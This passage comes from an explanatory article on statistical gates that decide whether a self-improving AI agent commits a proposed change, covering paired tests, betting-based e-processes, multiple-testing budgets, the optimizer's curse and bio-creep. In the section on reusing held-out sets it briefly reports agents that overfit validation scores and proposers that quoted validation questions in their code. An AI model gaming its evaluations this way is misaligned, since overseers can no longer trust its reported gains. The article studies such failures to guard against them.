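The sum has to include outcomes with exactly $F$ fixes as well as those with more. *SAGE* assigns $p = 1$ when there are no discordant pairs, which is correct only if the sum includes the observed count. If the code left out $F$ itself, any candidate without a break would get $p = 0$, and a candidate could pass with a single lucky fix.

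#### Results

The researchers compared the two gates on five benchmarks with four models, giving both the same number of proposed edits and the same token budget. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4:

| Benchmark | Solved tasks broken, greedy gate | Solved tasks broken, SAGE | Final score, greedy gate | Final score, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath (mathematics) | 36.5% | 0% | 34.15 | 48.78 |
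| OfficeQA (office documents) | 42.8% | 0% | 32.93 | 45.12 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 16.6% | 0% | 47.56 | 51.22 |
| SearchQA (factual questions) | 4.8% | 3.7% | 81.71 | 84.15 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household) | 2.5% | 1.9% | 66.58 | 72.92 |

SAGE had a lower regression rate than the greedy gate in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and the same rate in the other. Its final score was higher in all 20, by 8.73 points on average. A version that used the task-by-task comparison without the significance test gained 6.20 points, so most of the improvement did not require the test.

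The regression rate fell partly by construction, because the gate caps the quantity that the rate measures. The final scores are better evidence, but they have no repeated runs or error bars. On ALFWorld, the score rose by 6.3 points even though few solved tasks had broken under the greedy gate, so preventing breaks probably explains little of that gain.

The greedy baseline may also have been weaker than it could be. In *SAGE*, SkillOpt with a Qwen3.6 model scores 69.57 on SearchQA and 71.30 on ALFWorld. Yang and colleagues reported 80.3 and 82.1 for SkillOpt with the Qwen3.6 model they used, higher than the 76.08 and 72.91 that SAGE's gate reached. Their scores make the size of SAGE's advantage uncertain but do not cancel it, because the model versions and setups may differ. *SAGE* also omits the weight, cap and significance level used in the experiments, which makes the results hard to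 reproduce.

### Testing by betting

The exact test assumes that the gate checks the result once, after a number of tasks fixed in advance. Stopping as soon as a candidate looks good could save many model calls, but then the 5% level no longer holds. If the gate recalculates the p-value after every discordant pair and accepts the candidate the first time $p$ falls below 0.05, a candidate no better than the incumbent has about a 10% chance of being accepted within 20 discordant pairs, and that chance keeps rising as more results come in.

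*Testing by betting* avoids this problem. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each discordant pair being a fix. The bet is a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the gambler's current money, at even odds. A fix multiplies the money by $1 + \lambda$ and a break multiplies it by $1 - \lambda$. Ties change nothing. After $F$ fixes and $B$ breaks, the gambler has

$$E = (1 + \lambda)^F (1 - \lambda)^B.$$

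If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, a fix is no more likely than a break, so the gambler cannot expect to make money. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and fixes and breaks equally likely, the average multiplier is $0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1$. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the candidate is better. After 5 fixes and 3 breaks the gambler has $0.95, slightly less than at the start, while after 8 fixes and no breaks the gambler has $25.63.

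The gambler's money is an example of an *e-process*. *CELEUS* (2026), which applies the method to model evaluation, defines an e-process as a running quantity that is never negative, starts at 1 and depends only on the results so far. The hypothesis under test here is that the candidate is no better. If that is true, the expected value of the e-process when testing stops is at most 1, whatever the stopping rule.

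#### Why the gate can stop early

Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often luck alone can produce a large fortune. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, then for any error level $\alpha$,

$$\Pr\left[E \text{ ever reaches } 1/\alpha\right] \leq \alpha.$$

At the 5% level, the threshold is $1/0.05 = 20$. To see why the inequality holds, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $20 or when the tasks run out. The expected amount at that point is at most $1. The gambler's balance can't be negative, so reaching $20 more than 5% of the time would raise the average above $0.05 \times 20 = 1$, contradicting that limit.

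The inequality holds at every moment at once, so the gate can check after each task and accept the candidate as soon as $E$ reaches 20. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) contrasts this with classical p-values, which need a fixed sample size. The guarantee also holds for small samples because it follows from expected values, not the full distribution of the results, as *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) points out.

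The tasks should still come in random order. If an edit helps with Django bugs and hurts everything else, and the Django tasks come first, the gate could accept it before any of the other tasks run.

The right to stop at any time has a price, which is that a candidate needs more fixes to pass. The table shows the smallest number that passes at the 5% level, using a bet of 0.5:

| Breaks | Fixes needed, exact test | Fixes needed, betting |
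|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 |

#### The size of the bet

A large bet detects large improvements quickly but can miss small ones. If a gambler bets half the money each time, each break halves the money, and it takes about 1.7 fixes to make up for that. The money therefore tends to grow only if more than 63% of discordant pairs are fixes. In the sample-size example with a 2-point gain, 60% are fixes, so the gambler tends to lose in the long run. The gate would accept this improvement less than half the time, even with unlimited tasks.

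A bet of 0.2 is best for this candidate. With it, the test reaches the threshold after about 150 discordant pairs on average, close to the 155 that the fixed-size test needs for 80% power. But the right bet depends on the size of the improvement, which is unknown before the test.

### PACE

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, June 2026) uses this betting test to decide whether a self-improving agent should commit a candidate change, with a bet of 0.5 and a 5% significance level. If the evidence reaches 20, the agent commits the candidate and skips the remaining tasks. If the tasks run out first, it keeps the current version. The 5% level applies to each candidate separately, so errors can still add up over a long run.

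The agents were small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, solving school mathematics problems. A separate model proposed changes to their system prompts. The gates used 40 development problems. ZayxShawn measured the real effect of each commit on 120 fresh problems and counted the commit as false if accuracy did not rise.

One experiment tested whether the gates could find a real improvement. ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, and the proposer could make a large gain by removing it. The other experiment had no planted improvement, and its development scores were noisy because the agents sampled their answers at random.

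| Experiment and model | Commits per run, greedy | False commits, greedy | Accuracy change, greedy | Commits per run, PACE | Accuracy change, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted gain, 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | +57 points | 1.0 | +57 points |
| Planted gain, 3B | 3.0 | 30% | +54 points | 1.0 | +74 points |
| No planted gain, 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −5 points | 0.3 | 0 |
| No planted gain, 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3 points | 0.3 | −1 point |
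| No planted gain, 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a real improvement was planted, PACE made one commit per run, and it was always that improvement. The greedy gate usually found it too, but also added edits that did nothing or did harm. At 3B, the greedy gate's final gain had a standard deviation of 30 points, compared with 4 for PACE. ZayxShawn considers the 20-point gap between their average gains to be within the noise of five runs.

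When no gain was planted, the greedy gate kept changing the agent without improving it. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, with a standard deviation of 3.0 over three runs. At 1.5B, the average loss was smaller than the variation between runs, so the evidence for useless edits is stronger than the evidence for a drop in accuracy.

PACE made almost no commits in this experiment, but a gate that never accepted anything would have done equally well. PACE needs at least eight fixes to accept a change, which on 40 problems means a measured gain of at least 20 points.

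A paired test with a fixed number of problems did about as well as the betting test in both experiments, so the results support paired testing in general more than betting in particular. The advantage of betting was that it could stop early, which let it use about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy gate.

ZayxShawn, the sole author, found a similar pattern on a second set of arithmetic problems and on multiple-choice science questions. But all the experiments changed only prompts, used one family of small models, and had three to five runs per setting. It is unknown whether the savings carry over to agents that rewrite their own code.

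### When a greedy gate is the better choice

When ZayxShawn planted a milder handicap, worth about 18 points, the greedy gate recovered all of them but had a false-commit rate of 17%. PACE recovered 14 points on average. ZayxShawn advises against PACE when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one is worse than accepting a useless edit.

Suppose a candidate is tested on 200 tasks and its results differ from the current version's on 20 of them. The greedy gate accepts the candidate if it fixes at least 11 of those 20 tasks, while the exact test at the 5% level requires at least 15.

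| True change | Greedy gate accepts | Exact test accepts |
|---|---|---|
| +2 points | 76% | 13% |
| None | 41% | 2% |
| −2 points | 13% | 0.2% |

If half the candidates are 2 points better and half are 2 points worse, the greedy gate gains 0.63 points per candidate on average, about five times as much as the exact test. The greedy gate does better than the exact test as long as more than one in six of these candidates is an improvement. With fewer good candidates, its harmful commits outweigh its additional gains.

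This calculation weights breaks and fixes equally and does not penalize useless edits, so it suits a benchmark search better than a system that people rely on.

Very large gains do not need a sensitive test either. Yang and colleagues' runs with GPT-5.5 committed one to four edits per benchmark. On OfficeQA and LiveMath, a single accepted edit on each accompanied gains of 39.0 and 29.3 points, respectively. Gains that large would pass a paired test with a few dozen tasks, so the choice of gate matters most for small and moderate changes.

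### A failed test is not evidence of harm

When a candidate fails one of these tests, there is not enough evidence that it is better than the incumbent. It may be worse, equally good, or better by too little for the test to detect. For example, if a candidate fixes 5 of 100 tasks and breaks 3, the measured gain is 2 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs roughly from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 7.5. This result is a good reason to keep the incumbent, but it is not evidence of a regression.

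Showing harm requires a test in the opposite direction, whose p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce at least as many breaks. For 3 breaks in 8 discordant pairs, the p-value is 0.86. For 8 breaks and no fixes, it is 0.004, which is strong evidence of a regression. A gate that uses betting can run a second bet on breaks alongside the first and stop early if the candidate is clearly harmful.

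The distinction between "unproven" and "harmful" edits matters when the proposer learns from rejected edits. SkillOpt gives its proposer a list of rejected edits and the score drops that followed, so that it does not repeat them. This helped on all three benchmarks where Yang and colleagues tested it, by 1.6 to 4.6 points. With a stricter gate, more of the rejected edits would be harmless or slightly beneficial. Labelling them "unproven" instead of "harmful" would let the proposer retry them when more tasks are available.

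## Testing a long run of changes

A worthless candidate has at most a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, but a self-modifying system runs such tests again and again. If 30 worthless candidates each have a 5% chance of passing, independently of one another, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79.$$

With 100 such candidates, it is over 99%. The betting gate PACE does not remove this problem, because ZayxShawn's guarantee covers one candidate at a time.

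### Repetition, selection and reuse

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng et al., 2026) traces false commits in long runs to repetition, selection and reuse. Repetition is the problem just described. Selection happens within a round, when the proposer writes several candidates and the gate considers the one with the best score, which is probably partly due to luck. Reuse happens when every round uses the same held-out set, so earlier results influence what the proposer writes next.

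Repetition and selection cause errors even with fresh tasks in every round, and a gate can correct for both by adjusting for the number of tests it runs. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the error level equally among the tests. With 30 planned tests, each gets a level of 0.05/30, or about 0.0017, which keeps the chance of any false commit at or below 5%. To pass the exact test, a change with no breaks then needs ten fixes instead of five.

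Reusing test tasks is harder to correct for, because a significance test assumes that its data played no part in producing the candidate. If the proposer has already learned from the tasks, a candidate can pass by fitting those tasks without being any better on others.

### The optimizer's curse

The best of several noisy scores is usually too high, because a lucky candidate is more likely to come first. Decision theorists call this the *optimizer's curse*. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate its size for a proposer that writes $K$ candidates per round. If true effects and measurement errors follow normal distributions and the tasks are fresh, the winner's measured gain is too high on average by

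$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}\,\kappa_K.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, and $e$ is the standard deviation of each candidate's own measurement error. The factor $\kappa_K$ is the average value of the largest of $K$ standard normal draws, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16.

Suppose the true effects vary by 2 points and the errors by 4. With four candidates, the winner's measured gain is 3.7 points too high on average, and its true effect is only 0.9 points better than the average candidate's. With 16 candidates, the measured gain is 6.3 points too high and the true advantage is 1.6 points. Writing more candidates helps, but most of the extra measured gain is luck.

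The gate adds to the bias because it records only the gains that pass. With the same 4-point error, a single candidate that is truly 4 points worse than the incumbent passes a greedy gate 16% of the time. When it does, its score is too high by 6.1 points on average, so the log shows a gain of about 2 points when quality actually fell by 4.

Hu and Tang tested this on Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the setting. For commits in the first round, before any reuse, the gain was overstated by 9.1 points with 16 selection tasks, 3.2 points with 64 and 0.1 points with 256. The predicted overstatements were close on average (9.0, 3.8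 and 1.3 points) but several points off in some settings.

Testing the winner at the 5% level does not correct for selection. If a round has eight worthless candidates and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that the best of them passes is 34%. The gate can correct for this by dividing the significance level by eight, or by choosing the winner on one set of tasks and testing it on another. Hu and Tang recommend reporting the gain of a whole run by scoring the starting and current versions on tasks that were not used in any selection. With 64 such tasks, this removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

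### Reusing one held-out set

A held-out set can leak information even if the proposer sees only scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes such an attack on the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. Suppose a contestant submits 101 random lists of answers to 500 yes-or-no questions, then flips every answer in the lists that scored below 50%. The lists now score 51.8% on average. Taking the majority answer to each question produces a combined list that scores about 64% on the leaderboard but would still score only 50% on new questions.

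Their remedy, the *Ladder*, compares each submission with the best published score and announces a new best only if the improvement exceeds a fixed step. It also rounds the announced score to a multiple of that step. With a step of 1 point and a published best of 70%, the Ladder announces 70% for a submission that scores 70.8%, and 72% for one that scores 72.2%. In the attack, only a few random lists would set a new best, so the contestant would learn too little to combine them usefully. Blum and Hardt prove a limit on the error of the published best score, and this limit grows very slowly with the number of submissions.

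Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, protect answers to a wider range of questions. Applied to a self-modifying system, their method would give the proposer a training set to study freely and keep the held-out set behind an algorithm. For each candidate, the algorithm compares the scores on the two sets. If they agree to within a threshold, it returns the training score, which the proposer could have computed anyway. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with random noise added. (The threshold is noisy too.)

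With a threshold of about 4 points, the test returns 78% for a candidate that scores 78% on the training set and 76% on the held-out set. For a candidate that scores 78% and 69%, it returns a value near 69% and uses up part of a budget. The system can therefore test a very large number of candidates on the same held-out set, provided that few of them overfit. Once the budget is gone, the system needs a new held-out set.

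Both methods help keep scores accurate, but a gate still needs a rule for when a difference between two scores is large enough to count as an improvement.

#### How much harm reuse does

Reusing a benchmark has often caused less overfitting than the theoretical worst case, according to studies of the ImageNet image benchmark and Kaggle competitions cited by Chen and colleagues. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites one explanation, that overfitting through scores is harder when each question has many possible answers. But the same paper reports that when agents could see validation results for individual examples and were told to maximize the score aggressively, they found strategies that worked only with access to the validation set.

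More feedback seems to widen the gap between validation and held-out scores. In *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026), which evolves harnesses for answering questions about videos, the gap was 2.0 points when the proposer had the least feedback, 2.9 when it could read records of the runs, and 3.2 with the richest feedback. Hand-written harnesses had no gap. Proposers that could read the run records also quoted validation questions in their code 1.55 times as often as chance would predict.

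Reusing tasks can also make a greedy gate stricter. If luck has raised the incumbent's score on a fixed set of tasks, the next candidate has to beat that inflated score. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*. With 16 reused tasks, when the incumbent had itself won on those tasks, the measured gain from a commit was 5.2 points too high, compared with the 9.7 points that the model predicts for fresh tasks. The errors still build up over a run. In Hu and Tang's pre-registered experiments, the final instruction's score on the selection tasks exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 tasks, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

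#### A test that allows for reuse

Sun and colleagues' gate, REUSE, reports to the proposer only which candidate it accepted, if any, so the held-out tasks can influence later candidates only through this record of decisions. For any particular record, the next candidates would be the same whatever the tasks were, so an ordinary paired test is valid. The record can't be known in advance, so REUSE divides its error budget among all possible records.

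The number of possible records grows quickly. In round 10, with four candidates per round and two earlier commits, there are 36 ways to choose the rounds with commits and 16 ways to choose the winners, which makes 576 records. REUSE divides the 5% budget among these records and also among rounds, numbers of commits and candidates, which leaves a level of about 0.000000016 for each comparison. If half of that goes to the test and half to a lower bound on the gain, a candidate needs 27 fixes and no breaks to pass the test.

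If versions disagree on 10% of tasks, a candidate at this stage needs a true gain of roughly 8.6 points on 500 tasks or 1.9 points on 10,000, by Sun and colleagues' formula. The method is therefore best suited to tasks that can be run in large numbers at little expense. In their experiments, a language model made 200 rounds of changes to a program that classifies forest types, and the gate used 2,000 or 10,000 examples. REUSE made no false commits, while under other gates up to 20.7% of commits were false. The program's final accuracy with REUSE was within 0.04 points of its accuracy with the best competing method.

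*Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) similarly limits how much an accepted edit can reduce performance on new tasks, and accounts for the finite number of states that earlier decisions could have led to.

### Statistical Gödel Machines

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof that Schmidhuber's machine requires with a statistical test. Under its theorem, as stated in the 2026 revision, the chance of even one false commit in the whole run is at most a total budget $\delta$ if two conditions hold. First, a candidate that is no better than the incumbent must have at most an $\alpha_k$ chance of passing test $k$, whatever happened in earlier rounds, and the gate must set $\alpha_k$ before it has the results of that test. Second, the levels $\alpha_k$ must add up to no more than $\delta$.

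The proof uses the *union bound*: the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. If $F_k$ is the event that test $k$ produces a false commit, then

$$\Pr(F_1 \text{ or } F_2 \text{ or } \dots) \;\leq\; \sum_k \Pr(F_k) \;\leq\; \sum_k \alpha_k \;\leq\; \delta.$$

The tests don't have to be independent, and the run can be endless. If the measure of quality stays the same throughout, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every commit is an improvement. The theorem does not guarantee any commits, and it assumes that no candidate can change the test or the record of how much of $\delta$ has been used.

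Using fresh tasks in every round satisfies the first condition. Wu and colleagues also allow a fixed pool, as long as the gate draws tasks from it at random, with replacement, after the candidate is final. The conclusion then applies only to that pool. A proposer that has memorized the answers is better on the pool, so the test would correctly accept it even if it were no better on other tasks.

#### Spending the budget

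For a run of unknown length, one suitable rule is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}.$$

The levels add up to 0.05 because $\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}$, so neighbouring terms cancel in the sum. A betting test at level $\alpha_k$ needs evidence of $1/\alpha_k$. With a bet of 0.5, the requirements for a candidate with no breaks are:

| Test | Level | Evidence needed | Straight fixes needed |
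|---|---|---|---|
| Any test, without a run-level budget | 0.05 | 20 | 8 |
| 1st | 0.025 | 40 | 10 |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 2,200 | 19 |
| 30th | 0.000054 | 18,600 | 25 |
| 100th | 0.000005 | 202,000 | 31 |

If the number of tests is capped at 30 in advance, the gate can give each test an equal share of the budget, and each change then needs 16 straight fixes to pass. Failed tests also use up their share, and restarting the program must not reset the count. The system can save budget by screening candidates on development tasks first, because only candidates that go on to the formal test use a share.

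#### What strictness costs

Wu and colleagues tried the gate on a small numerical problem for which they could calculate the true quality of every version. The system estimated the integrals of 36 functions, and each proposal changed the number of intervals the system used. They measured quality as the share of integrals estimated to within a given tolerance. They did 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. Every proposal first went through a screen of eight paired comparisons, and the simplest gate accepted every proposal that passed.

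| Gate | Runs with a false commit | Final quality | Paired comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Screen, then a test at 5% each time | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Screen, then a test within the run-level budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |

The run-level budget eliminated false commits but required 8.9 times as many comparisons. Separate 5% tests did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons, so the experiment is stronger evidence for adding a proper test than for using the budget. With a stricter tolerance, even the screen alone made no false commits and reached the same final quality as the other gates.

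Wu and colleagues also simulated runs with a mixture of helpful, useless and harmful candidates. With separate 5% tests, 3.35% to 3.95% of runs had a false commit, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% under the budget. But the budget also lowered final quality in all four settings. In one setting where the best candidates gave only small gains, the budgeted gate accepted 0.32 improvements per run instead of 1.30, and total improvement fell from 0.121 to 0.031. At least 98.7% of the reduction in runs with false commits came from runs whose only false commits were useless edits, so the stricter gate prevented very little harm.

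Part of the loss came from a bet that was too large for such small gains, but a better test could not have made up for all of it. For a gain of 0.10 on the simulation's scale, the gate's chance of accepting a candidate that had passed the screen was 28.7% at the 5% level and 4.6% at the level of the tenth test. The best possible test with the same 512 observations would have had a 14.6% chance at that later level.

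### TRUST

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, argue that preventing every false commit blocks too many improvements. Their gate, TRUST, limits the share of commits that are bad. It counts a commit as unacceptable if the new version is worse than the incumbent by a margin $\varepsilon$ or more. If a run has $R$ commits and $F$ of them are unacceptable, the *false evolution rate* is the expected value of the share:

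$$\mathrm{FER}_\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F}{\max(R, 1)}\right].$$

If two of a run's ten commits are unacceptable, its share is 0.2. A run with no commits has a share of zero. The user sets a budget $q$, and TRUST is designed to keep the rate at or below $q$.

#### A budget that grows with success

An error made after many commits has less effect on the share of unacceptable commits. If there are already $R$ commits, a new one will be at most $1/(R+1)$ of the final total, so testing it at level $\alpha$ adds at most $\alpha/(R+1)$ to the expected share. TRUST deducts this amount from the budget in every round, so the expected share over the whole run cannot exceed $q$.

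Splitting $q = 0.30$ equally across 30 rounds gives each round 0.01. The test level is 0.01 before the first commit and $5 \times 0.01 = 0.05$ after four commits. TRUST therefore becomes more lenient with each commit, while the levels in the table above fall whether or not the gate has accepted anything.

A language model can also shift more of the budget to candidates it rates as promising. The guarantee holds even if the ratings are wrong, because the total budget stays the same. Gao and colleagues tested this addition in only one setting, where the final score was 44.91% with it and 43.78% without it. The difference is smaller than either figure's standard error.

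#### The correction for reused tasks

TRUST draws its tasks from a fixed pool, so they recur in later rounds. With $\varepsilon = 0.10$, the test checks whether the candidate's average difference from the incumbent is above −10 points. For tasks that have appeared before, TRUST raises this threshold by an allowance, which was 2 points in the main experiments. If half the tasks still available in a round are old, the threshold for the next draw is −9 points, and if all of them are old, it is −8.

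The guarantee assumes that this allowance is large enough. On reused tasks, a candidate that is truly at least 10 points worse must still appear at least 8 points worse on average, whatever happened earlier in the run. Hu and Tang's results suggest that 2 points may often be enough. For commits against an already selected incumbent, the measured gain was too high by 1.9 points with 64 reused tasks and by 0.5 points with 256. But those are averages, and a candidate that contains the answers to old tasks would violate the assumption. Gao and colleagues have no method for determining the right allowance from data.

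#### Results

The experiments used two models and three benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that require several documents), DROP (reading with some arithmetic) and APPS (programming). Each gate had 30 rounds and five runs per setting, with 200 validation tasks and 300 separate test tasks. The table shows the gain in test score and the share of commits that brought no improvement.

| Benchmark and model | Gain, greedy | Gain, TRUST | No improvement, greedy | No improvement, TRUST |
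|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.87 | 11.58 | 64.67% | 10.00% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 20.66 | 27.72 | 44.67% | 0% |
| DROP, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.24 | 31.47 | 35.28% | 0% |
| DROP, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 15.15 | 17.22 | 37.38% | 0% |
| APPS, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.89 | 34.55 | 41.08% | 0% |
| APPS, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 28.03 | 26.53 | 50.44% | 6.67% |
| Average | 23.64 | 24.84 | 45.59% | 2.78% |

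Compared with the greedy gate, TRUST cut the share of useless or harmful commits from 45.59% to 2.78%, but its average final gain was only 1.2 points higher. The greedy gate ended higher in two settings, by 4.8 points on DROP with DeepSeek and by 1.5 on APPS with Qwen. The greedy gate accepted 38% to 60% of the candidates that were real improvements, compared with 11% to 21% for TRUST, and these extra improvements could outweigh the bad commits. TRUST was much steadier during a run, with its largest fall in true score averaging 0.05 points, compared with 5.0 for the greedy gate.

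The error rate is much lower than the guarantee requires. With these settings, the guarantee is only that, on average, no more than 30% of commits will lose 10 points or more. Smaller losses are allowed and can accumulate, a problem known in medicine as bio-creep.

### Any error, the share of errors, or each decision

The three kinds of guarantee give very different results when most candidates are useless. Suppose a system tests 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are improvements and 900 are useless, and a test at the 5% level detects half the improvements. A gate that limits only the error rate of each decision to 5% accepts 50 improvements and about 45 useless edits, so 47% of its commits are false. Limiting the share of false commits to 10% would allow about five of them alongside 45 improvements. Limiting the chance of any false commit to 5% would usually prevent them all, but the gate would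 probably miss many of the 50 improvements that the first gate accepts.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, prefers to limit the chance of any error and describes a commit as irreversible. Wu and colleagues are more careful, noting that a system can often restore an old version but may not recover the resources it spent or the opportunities it missed. The argument for limiting the chance of any error is strongest for a system in use, where one bad commit can do damage before anyone removes it.

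Gao and colleagues argue for limiting the share of bad commits because a strict gate may never accept anything. They tested two gates based on Wu and colleagues' method, and one made no commits while the other made three in 30 runs. However, both gates used general-purpose bounds that need a lot of data. The 2026 revision of *Statistical Gödel Machines* uses betting and exact paired tests, which can detect smaller gains. Limiting the share also has a drawback, because it counts a disastrous commit the same as one that barely exceeds the margin.

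Limiting the error rate of each decision worked better in these experiments than expected from the 79% figure. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, PACE averaged 1.1% non-improving commits, fewer than TRUST, and a gain of 22.4 points. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, fewer than 4% of 40-round runs had a false commit when each decision used a separate 5% test. Many candidates failed the initial screen, and a betting test with a limited number of tasks often has an actual error rate well below its stated level. These results cover runs of only 30 or 40 rounds, and false commits will keep accumulating in longer runs.

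The choice of gate may also matter less to the final result than the number of tasks. In Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs, neither a gate calibrated on earlier runs nor one that chose the winner on half the tasks and confirmed it on the other half beat greedy acceptance. More selection tasks increased the real gain on question classification but not on mathematics. A greedy gate with a few hundred tasks is therefore a reasonable choice for a search that ends with a single check of the final version. A run-level guarantee is more worthwhile when people use the system throughout the run, because every bad commit affects them.

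### Whether the gate must eventually stop

Under a fixed total budget, each later candidate needs stronger evidence, but a fixed number of tasks limits how much evidence a candidate can produce. Suppose candidate and incumbent always disagree on 20 tasks. With a bet of 0.5, the strongest possible result is 20 fixes and no breaks, which gives evidence of about 3,325. Under the rule $0.05/[k(k+1)]$, the 13th test requires 3,640. From then on, the gate rejects every candidate, however good it is.

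Wu and colleagues prove a more general version. If the levels have a finite sum and no single test can favour a candidate by more than a fixed amount, the expected total number of commits is finite, so the gate almost certainly stops accepting eventually. The theorem's limit on the expected number of commits is too large to give a useful estimate of when this happens. With 512 observations per test, it is $2^{512}$ times the error budget.

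A gate can avoid this by using more tasks as the run goes on. The number of straight fixes it needs rises slowly, from 19 at the tenth test to 31 at the hundredth and 42 at the thousandth. A slower spending rule also helps in very long runs. Sengupta's rule makes the level proportional to $1/[k \log^2(k+1)]$. At the thousandth test, this level is about six times that of Wu and colleagues' rule, though at the tenth it is lower. Sengupta still accepts that the gate "may rationally abstain" forever, so the design keeps the best solution to each task even when the gate rejects the harness that produced it. Sengupta did not prove that the complete system is safe, and left this gate out of the live coding experiments because the gate took too long to run.

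Cai and colleagues, whose framework is also called Safe Harness, show that a gate can stall for reasons unrelated to its error budget. One reason is a fixed tolerance for losses on solved tasks, which limits progress, and measurement error lowers that limit further. Their rule based on measured losses can exceed the limit, so the limit comes from the fixed tolerance rather than from the agent.

Even with a different rule, small gains take many runs to measure. As an agent approaches a perfect score, the largest possible gain shrinks. Cai and colleagues prove that in the worst case, halving the remaining gap at least doubles the minimum number of candidate runs that any reliable gate needs. In the example they analyse, halving the gap means their method needs about four times as many tasks and about four times as many runs on each.

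Their experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, shows that a gate can reject good edits because it has too little evidence. The gate accepted two of 288 proposed harness edits. Cai and colleagues then ran every working candidate three times on separate tasks. Between 26% and 39% appeared to meet the target for improvement, depending on how the system had generated the edits, though the uncertainty was wide. One rejected edit gained at least 5.6 points on those tasks, with 95% confidence. The gate had rejected it because 48 validation tasks were too few to establish the required gain.

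When a gate stalls like this, adding tasks is safer than giving it a new error budget. A new 5% budget every month would let it accept candidates more easily, but the guarantee would cover only one month at a time. If errors in different months are independent, the chance of at least one false commit over a year could reach 46%.

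## Small losses that add up

A gate can apply its rule correctly at every step while the system gets worse. Suppose a system solves 80% of its tasks, and its gate accepts any candidate that is no more than 1 percentage point worse than the current version. If the gate accepts 20 changes that each lower the true success rate by 0.8 points, every change is within the tolerance, but the system ends up solving only 64% of its tasks.

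The run-level guarantees do not prevent this, because they limit how often a gate accepts a change that violates its rule, and none of these 20 changes violated it. The decline is possible because the rule tolerates small losses. Under the strict rule that Wu and colleagues use, quality can fall only through a false commit.

### The predecessor and the anchor

A gate that compares each candidate only with its predecessor never measures the total loss. On 500 tasks with 10% discordant pairs, the standard error of one comparison is about 1.4 points, so a loss of 0.8 points is hard to tell from noise. Adding up the 20 measured changes doesn't help much. If each comparison uses fresh tasks, the standard error of the sum is about 6.3 points, and the sum is also too favourable because it includes only candidates that passed.

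A *fixed anchor* is an old version that the operators keep and rerun alongside newer ones. After five of these commits, each losing 0.8 points, the true loss against the original version is 4 points. If the two versions disagree on 20% of the 500 tasks, the standard error of a direct comparison is 2 points, so the loss is already twice the standard error. After 20 commits, the loss is unmistakable. Allowing a loss of at most 1 point against the anchor, instead of the predecessor, would rule out the second commit, because it would bring the total loss to 1.6 points.

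A better statistical test slows the decline but does not stop it. On those 500 tasks, a gate that accepts any measured loss of up to 1 point passes a candidate with a true loss of 0.8 points 56% of the time. A gate that requires evidence at the 5% level that the true loss is below 1 point passes it about 7% of the time. The full 16-point decline would take about 36 such candidates with the first gate and about 300 with the second, and an unattended system could still produce that many.

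A smaller tolerance also slows the decline, but it can block good changes. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) tested a gate for agents that process credit applications. With a tolerance of 0.005, the gate rejected an exactly correct repair 24 times, and the system recovered in only 5 of 10 runs. The repair changed the output in many cases, and random execution errors made enough of those outputs wrong to exceed the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.010, all 10 runs recovered. Neither setting let a harmful change through, so the experiment does not measure the benefit of the smaller tolerance.

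### Bio-creep

Medical statisticians call this kind of decline *bio-creep*. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine trials, explains how it happens with drugs. If a trial shows drug B is not much worse than drug A, and a later trial shows the same for drug C against drug B, small losses can go unnoticed from one drug to the next. The paper proposes basing the tolerated loss partly on the reference drug's original placebo-controlled trials.

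Feng, Emerson and Simon applied the idea to software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019; published in *Biometrics* in 2021). The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers update approved diagnostic software under rules agreed in advance, without a new review each time. Feng and colleagues asked which rules would be safe if a manufacturer could propose any update, including a harmful one.

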